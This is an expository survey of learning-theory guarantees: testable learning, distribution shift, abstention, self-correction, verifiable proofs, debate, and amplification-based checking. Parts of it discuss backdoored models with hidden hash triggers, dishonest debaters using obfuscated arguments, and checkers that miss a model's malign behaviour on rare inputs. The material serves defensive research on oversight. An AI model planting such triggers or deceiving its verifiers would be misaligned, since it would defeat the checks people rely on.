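For halfspaces, the original tester and learner took time of about n^(1/ε⁴), and follow-up work reduced this to n^(1/ε²). That matches the time for learning without a test, so the test adds little to the running time. It also matches a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, as most known learning algorithms could. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, though, n^(1/ε²) is 10^200, so the result doesn't show that learning is practical at this accuracy, with or without the test.

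For some other rules, the test is far more expensive than the learning. The table leaves out constants and logarithms in the exponents.

| Rules | Assumed inputs | Learning alone | Learning with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Normal | n^(1/ε²) | n^(1/ε²) |
| Convex sets | Normal | n^(√n/ε⁴) | At least 2^n |
| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | 2^(√n/ε²) | At least 2^n |

A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and a monotone function never changes from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. The lower bound for convex sets uses the stored list of normal points. In many dimensions, nearly all of the points on even an exponentially long list are corners, meaning that none lies between the others. For any selection of these corners, some convex set contains exactly those points from the list, so the learner can only guess the labels of points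 it has not seen. The tester still has to accept, because the inputs look normal. This limit is also statistical, since any tester and learner need exponentially many examples to avoid it.

Checking the learner's rule on fresh labelled data is enough if the labels contain no noise. But suppose the labels may be noisy and the rule is wrong 25% of the time. The tester should accept if no halfspace does better, but reject if a perfect halfspace exists and the learner missed it because the inputs weren't normal. Fresh data can't distinguish these cases, because the rule's error rate is 25% in both. That rate is all some users need, but testable learning adds the assurance that no other rule in the class would do much better.

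Less demanding goals take much less computation. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) runs in polynomial time if each label is flipped with at most some fixed probability (Massart noise), or if an error of a constant times opt is acceptable. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the origin.

*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) recommends the same pattern for algorithms in general. A "testable algorithm" either gives a correct answer or throws a "Tantrum", and it must not throw one if its assumptions hold. Researchers have also applied the pattern outside learning, for example to estimating the number of triangles in a graph.

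### When the inputs change

Fresh labelled data don't help if the model will face inputs from a new distribution and nobody has labels for them. The earlier bound for this case multiplies the failure rate by c, the largest factor by which any input becomes more likely, and c can be very large. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner examine labelled inputs from the old distribution D and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution D′. Whatever D′ is, the learner must either reject or return a rule with error at most ε under D′. If D′ equals D, it must accept with high probability.

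One of their methods checks how often new inputs fall where the labelled data leave the answer uncertain. Suppose each input has two readings and the true rule is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. The learner uses the training data to find the boundary's direction to within one degree on either side. It can then be wrong only in two thin wedges along the boundary, which cover four of the 360 degrees and contain about 1.1% of inputs under the normal distribution. If about 1% of the new inputs also fall there, the learned rule's error under D′ is at most about 1%, whatever else has changed. If 30% do, the learner rejects.

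This fails when the boundary is so far out that the training data contain hardly any inputs beyond it. Suppose a million training inputs drawn from a normal distribution are all safe. By the rule of three, the unsafe region has a probability of at most about 3 in a million, so its boundary is at least 4.5 standard deviations from the centre. The learner can't locate the boundary, but it can compare the moments of the new inputs with those of the normal distribution. If the average tenth power of the new inputs is 945 in every direction, as it is for a standard normal variable, at most 945/4.5^10 of them, or about 0.03%, are beyond the boundary. A rule that always answers "safe" is therefore wrong at most that often under D′. If 1% of the new inputs were beyond the boundary, the average tenth power in that direction would be above 30,000, and the learner would reject.

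Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods to learn halfspaces under normally distributed training inputs in time n^O(log(1/ε)), provided that some halfspace labels both distributions correctly. Matching moments alone would take about n^(1/ε²), so for ε = 0.01 the combination lowers the exponent from about 10,000 to about 5, ignoring constants. They also give algorithms for decision trees and for combinations of several halfspaces, and again prove that convex sets and monotone functions require time exponential in n.

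Some of the remaining computation may be unavoidable. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) proves that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can give such a guarantee, even for one halfspace, unless both labels are reasonably common in training. This condition does not hold when failures are rare, because nearly all the training labels are then the same.

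The test also can't detect a change in the correct labels. If a new type of seal makes some formerly safe readings unsafe, the unlabelled inputs may look exactly as before. Let λ now be the lowest sum of errors under D and D′ that any single rule in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an error much below λ. For halfspaces through the origin, they achieve an error of a constant times λ, plus ε, in polynomial time.

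*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which replace the sharp jump of a halfspace with a smooth transition. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and the tails of their distribution are not too heavy. These guarantees still cover only rules that the learner itself produces, assuming a simple rule fits the data, so they don't certify a large network that someone else has trained. If such a network fails on inputs with a particular hash, the new inputs can match every moment the tester checks and still trigger the failure.

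### Abstaining on single inputs

Rejecting a whole data set can be wasteful. If 1% of the pumps at a new site are cracked, an operator would rather have the model abstain on those pumps and make predictions for the others. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) introduced PQ learning for this, where P is the training distribution and Q the new one. The learner again sees labelled inputs from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a rule and a set of inputs to use it on, and abstains on all others. It must rarely give a wrong answer under Q and rarely abstain under P.

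The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, first finds a rule h that fits the training data. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two rules, so the algorithm abstains wherever they differ. It repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a small fraction of the remaining new inputs. The imitator that defers to its demonstrator uses disagreement in a similar way, but it needs an explicit list of hypotheses with prior weights.

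If some rule in the class is always right, the error rate under Q is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples of each kind. With d = 1,000 and n = 10 million, that is about 1%. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the unlabelled inputs are provably necessary. The guarantee also holds when an adversary chooses the new inputs one by one, a case that *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also treats.

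PQ learning doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on the new inputs. If it abstains on a fraction ε of inputs under P, it may abstain on up to cε of them under Q, and c can be large enough to let it abstain on every input. The operator can at least see the abstentions, unlike an increase in the failure rate.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron to an imitator that takes a sequence of actions in an environment whose behaviour may have changed since training. The imitator can stop partway, and the algorithm certifies whole sequences of actions rather than individual answers.

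The search for a disagreeing rule takes the most computation. PQ learning is between ordinary PAC learning and agnostic learning in difficulty, and researchers believe it is intractable even for some simple classes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that accepting or rejecting a whole data set is equivalent to abstaining on single inputs if the learner must work for every training distribution, even though the learner makes only one decision per data set. An efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects whole data sets can serve as a subroutine for one that abstains on single inputs.

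The known hardness results for PQ learning therefore carry over, including those for halfspaces, even when no input lies near the boundary. An efficient learner of either kind must assume something about its training inputs, such as that they are normally distributed. Klivans and colleagues point out that the tools of testable learning can also check this assumption, so the learner accepts only if both the training inputs and the new ones pass.

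## Turning correctness on most inputs into correctness on each input

A guarantee for a group, or for data that passed a test, still allows wrong answers on particular inputs, but some tasks allow a stronger guarantee. If the right answers on different inputs are related in a known way, a user can use a program that is right on most inputs to find the right answer on any input. If right answers have proofs that are easy to check, a user can reject the wrong ones. Both methods depend on the structure of the task, and neither requires reading the model's code.

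### Correcting a program with its own answers

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced self-correction in 1990. Their simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Suppose a program P is meant to compute f but is wrong on 1% of inputs, and we want f(x) for one particular x. We pick a random input r and compute

P(x + r) − P(r).

If both answers are right, their difference is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). The input r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only rearranges the possible inputs. Each answer therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. This holds for every x, including those on which P itself is always wrong.

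We can make the calculation more reliable by repeating it three times with independent choices of r and taking the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has probability at most 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. With 55 repetitions, the chance of a wrong majority is below 2^-100. For 100-bit inputs, some fixed list of 55 values of r therefore works for every input, by the same counting argument that followed Yao's principle.

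Self-correction also defeats hidden triggers. Let f report whether a certain subset of the 100 input bits contains an odd number of ones. This function is linear if adding r to x means flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one. Suppose P is wrong whenever the hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. The corrected program is wrong with probability at most about 2^-79 on every input, even one with such a hash, because it runs P on r and x + r, which each look random, instead of on x. An attacker who knows a trigger therefore gains nothing by entering it, regardless of the attacker's computing power. However, P must not carry information from one run to the next, since it could compute x from r and x + r. The 2024 paper *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* uses a similar idea to remove planted failures when the correct labels follow a simple enough pattern.

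We still need evidence that P is right on most inputs, and for functions like this one, much of it can come from P alone. We pick random x and y and check whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). If P differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs, each check fails with probability at least 1%. By the rule of three, 300 checks without a failure give 95% confidence that P agrees with some linear function on 99% of inputs. To confirm that it is the right function, we can compute corrected answers for the 100 inputs that contain a single 1 and compare them with known answers, because those 100 values determine a linear function.

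### The permanent

A problem is random self-reducible if one can compute the answer on any input from the answers on several other inputs, each uniformly random on its own. Linear functions have this property and are easy to compute, but some very hard problems have it too.

The best-known example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, we consider every way of choosing one entry from each row with no two in the same column, multiply the entries in each choice, and add up the products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. A table with n rows has n! such products. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as any problem in #P, the class that includes counting a model's failing inputs.

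Let A be the n × n table whose permanent we want, and let R be a random table of the same size, with all arithmetic modulo a prime larger than n + 1. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, because each product has n factors. Its values at t = 1, 2, …, n + 1 determine the whole polynomial, including its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A. Each of the n + 1 tables A + tR used here is uniformly random.

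If a table has 10 rows and the program is wrong on 1% of tables, the 11 answers include an error at most 11% of the time. Taking the majority result from three attempts gives a wrong answer at most 3.4% of the time. With 100 rows, the 101 answers would include about one error on average, so this simple method needs a more accurate program.

An efficient program for nearly all tables would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for every table. Bogdanov and Safra describe a similar equivalence for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If every PSPACE problem had an efficient errorless heuristic that answered on even a small polynomial fraction of uniform inputs, efficient randomised algorithms could solve every PSPACE problem on every input.

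Most tasks for learned algorithms have no such structure. For example, adding random bits to the description of a pump produces a description of a different pump, or of one that could not exist. Knowing whether the new pump is safe does not help determine whether the original is.

### Why the method stops short of NP-complete problems

Satisfiability and the other NP-complete problems would be the most useful ones to correct in this way, but non-adaptive reductions almost certainly can't do it. Both methods above are of this kind, meaning that no question depends on the answer to another. In a paper first presented in 2003, Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that if such a reduction turned average-case success on some NP problem into worst-case success on an NP-complete one, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, each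 containing the one before, and most theorists believe that it never stops growing.

The idea behind the proof is simplest when the reduction's questions come from a fixed distribution. To convince a sceptic that a formula is unsatisfiable, a prover could answer the reduction's questions. The prover would have to back every "yes" with a short proof, so it could lie only by answering "no" when the truth was "yes". A sceptic who knew how often the answer should be "yes" would notice many such lies. Unsatisfiable formulas would then have a kind of short proof, which would make the hierarchy collapse.

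Weaker upgrades are possible within NP, from answering a few inputs to answering nearly all of them, but not every input. Bogdanov and Safra prove one for errorless heuristics in the form of polynomial-size circuits. If every NP problem has such circuits that answer on about an n^(-2/9) fraction of uniformly random inputs (about 5% for million-bit inputs), then every NP problem has such circuits that answer on all but an arbitrarily small fraction. The method hides the input among many random ones in a larger NP problem, and queries the circuit for that problem, drawing new random inputs each time, until it gets an answer that settles the original question.

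Some newer reductions avoid the 2003 limit by using the fact that the average-case algorithm is itself an efficient program, instead of only calling it as a black box. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, came fairly close to an equivalence for all of NP by proving that it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of source of labelled examples. In the first, some efficient program of size s labels every example correctly. In the second, no program even n^ε times that size does noticeably better than guessing, where ε shrinks slowly as the inputs get longer.

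If NP were easy on average, earlier techniques would give a learner that finds a fairly small program with some advantage over guessing. Raising the factor from n^ε to 1.01n would let that learner distinguish the two cases, so efficient average-case algorithms for all NP problems would imply efficient worst-case ones. Hirahara left this improvement open. Even with it, the result would not correct a particular trained model.

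### Models that prove their answers

An alternative is to leave the wrong answers in place and make sure that users can recognise them. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier V, an efficient program that a person has written for the task. V may ask the model several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects. This is an interactive proof, a concept from 1980s cryptography. Three conditions describe the system:

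- **Completeness:** some honest prover can make V accept the right answer on every input.
- **Soundness:** for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s.
- **Verifiability:** for an input drawn from D, V accepts the trained model's answer with probability at least β.

The first two are worst-case guarantees about V that V's author proves in advance. The third is an average-case guarantee about the model, and random testing is enough to establish it. Soundness holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows V's code, so it doesn't depend on how the model works or whether someone has obfuscated it.

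If the inputs change, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but V still accepts a wrong one with probability at most s. The average-case guarantee affects only how often the model is useful. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong can be larger than s if V rarely accepts. Repeating the protocol k times lowers s to s^k, so five repetitions reduce an s of 1% to one in ten billion.

Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. To prove that the answer for 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies the integer coefficients 1 and −1. V checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. A wrong answer can't pass both checks, so s is zero. For example, 51 fails because it doesn't divide 212. The number 1 divides both, but it fails because any sum of integer multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

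They trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, in three ways on numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of proofs that V accepts. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and the trainer updates the weights only when V accepts. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so it follows transcript learning. In annotated transcript learning, the examples also include some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the divisor and the two integers. The table gives results for 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

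| Training | Right answer | Accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None given |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

For more than a third of the pairs, the model trained on plain transcripts gave a right answer but couldn't prove it. Annotating the transcripts nearly closed this gap. Each annotation run took about 75 minutes, while verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor. The annotated models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the examples showed, so they did more than copy it out.

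Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning reaches any achievable level of verifiability if the training objective is concave, meaning that any local maximum is also a global one. The number of transcripts required grows with the square of the proof's length. Training objectives for neural networks generally aren't concave, and there is no similar theorem yet for learning from verifier feedback. A user doesn't need such a theorem, though, because V rejects wrong answers however training turns out.

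### What the task must provide

The task needs a precise definition of a right answer and a verifier that does less work than finding the answer. In principle, interactive proofs cover every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, but the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation. Theorists have built proofs with efficient provers for many polynomial-time problems, including those that shallow circuits can solve. The experiment used a separate model for its one task, and each new task would need its own verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers, but learning a verifier does not by itself prove that it is sound.

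A pump classifier could prove that it applied a written safety rule correctly, but this kind of proof wouldn't show that the rule is right about real pumps. Many other tasks depend on human judgement, which theorists model as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. No single-prover system with an efficient verifier works for every computation that uses an oracle, because the result may depend on all the oracle's answers, and the verifier would then have to check every one.

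Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, avoid this problem for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgements and would survive changes to any 5% of them. The model states what all 10,000 judgements would be, and people check 100 of them at random. If more than 5% are false, the chance of finding no false ones is below 0.6%. If 5% or fewer are false, the conclusion is still right. The full protocol also requires a proof that the conclusion follows from the judgements. The guarantee holds for each input, but it doesn't cover a legal contract that one bad clause could ruin.

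### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for tasks that people can't judge directly. One model defends an answer by breaking it into subclaims, and a second model picks a subclaim to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge.

If both models have limited computing power, a dishonest one can win with an obfuscated argument. Suppose it outputs the claim that a 2,048-bit number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and outputs a subclaim for each range that it contains no factor. Both models can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so at least one subclaim must be false. But the challenger would have to factor the number to find a false one.

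Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the challenger's job. The new protocol works like this:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. The prover earns a reward if these show that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named.
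4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

In the example, the estimator can assign probability 1 to exactly one of the ten subclaims being false, and 10% to each being the false one, which implies that the original claim is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. Repeating this for another round reduces the error to 0.01, so the prover earns almost nothing.

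The protocol assumes that a true answer has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with ρ = 4. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that comes up.

Let d be the number of times the argument splits. Under these assumptions, an honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every input, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward to at most

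Pr[the prover's answer is right] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

A prover whose average reward is close to 1/ρ^(d+1) must therefore be right on nearly all inputs if η is small enough. This second bound holds without stability, so dishonest provers lose on average even when they use unstable arguments. However, the protocol also rejects true answers that have only unstable arguments. The July 2026 revision fixes an error in an earlier version of the main theorem by redefining stability.

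The estimator's computation grows as 1/η², so the method saves work only for quite stable arguments. If a proof has a million steps that must all be right, splitting it in half 20 times gives ρ = 2 and a guaranteed reward of only 2^-21, about one in two million. Since η must be smaller than that, the bound on the estimator's computation is above 4 × 10^12, far more than checking a million steps would take.

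Debate extends the range of tasks but does not guarantee correctness on each input. The bound on a dishonest prover's reward is an average over inputs, so the prover may still win with wrong answers on a few of them. The theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds well to the prover. Chen and colleagues doubt that debate in general can rely on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. Human judges may also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a fallible human verifier and examines whether earlier guarantees limit false acceptance for every prover or only the average error.

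### Checking the same model many times

Christiano hopes to get worst-case reliability from a checker that is good only on average. His plan uses amplification, in which a system answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing them to copies of a model. If the model does well on most of the easier questions, the system should do well on most of the hard ones. One hard question would be which input, if any, causes a newly trained model to behave malignly.

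An unreliable checker can still be useful here because it can be run repeatedly. If each check has a 10% chance of missing a given bad input, six independent checks have a one-in-a-million chance of all missing it. The 10% is the failure rate of each check, not the fraction of inputs on which the new model fails.

Wei Dai objected that good average performance doesn't make the misses independent. The checker might find all the ordinary problems but consistently miss some obscure kind. It might even fail only on the model that developers are about to use, which would barely change its average.

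Christiano replied that performance would be averaged over the checks the system actually performs. About half of the system's tasks would be to check the current model, so a checker that kept missing that model's flaws would perform poorly on average. Since the current model changes during training, he relies on a regret bound, which keeps the checker's average performance close to that of the best model in some comparison class on any sequence of tasks.

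Dai pointed out that if the bound leaves room for 1,000 more mistakes, the next 1,000 checks could all be wrong. Christiano agreed, but said developers could then run 1,001 checks, probably still for a tiny part of the cost of training. Once a model seemed safe, they could also stop training it and check it for much longer.

Dai also worried that the remaining mistakes might come after deployment, when the tasks change and human feedback is too slow to correct them. Christiano accepted that the system would then need new training data, as any learned system would. He thought it more likely than not that people's part in the process could shrink to very simple questions or disappear, if amplification works at all.

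Christiano's reply works only if some model in the comparison class can find the bad inputs. If a model misbehaves only when it receives the prime factors of a certain 2,048-bit number, no efficient checker is likely to find those factors. The regret bound can then hold even if all 1,001 checks miss the problem, because the comparison models would miss it too. Christiano acknowledged that simply asking for a bad input won't work, and that finding a version of the task that a model can learn is an open research problem. Self-correction uses a fresh random r in each trial, which makes the errors independent whatever the program does. Nothing similar makes repeated checks of the same model independent, so a checker can miss the same flaw every time.
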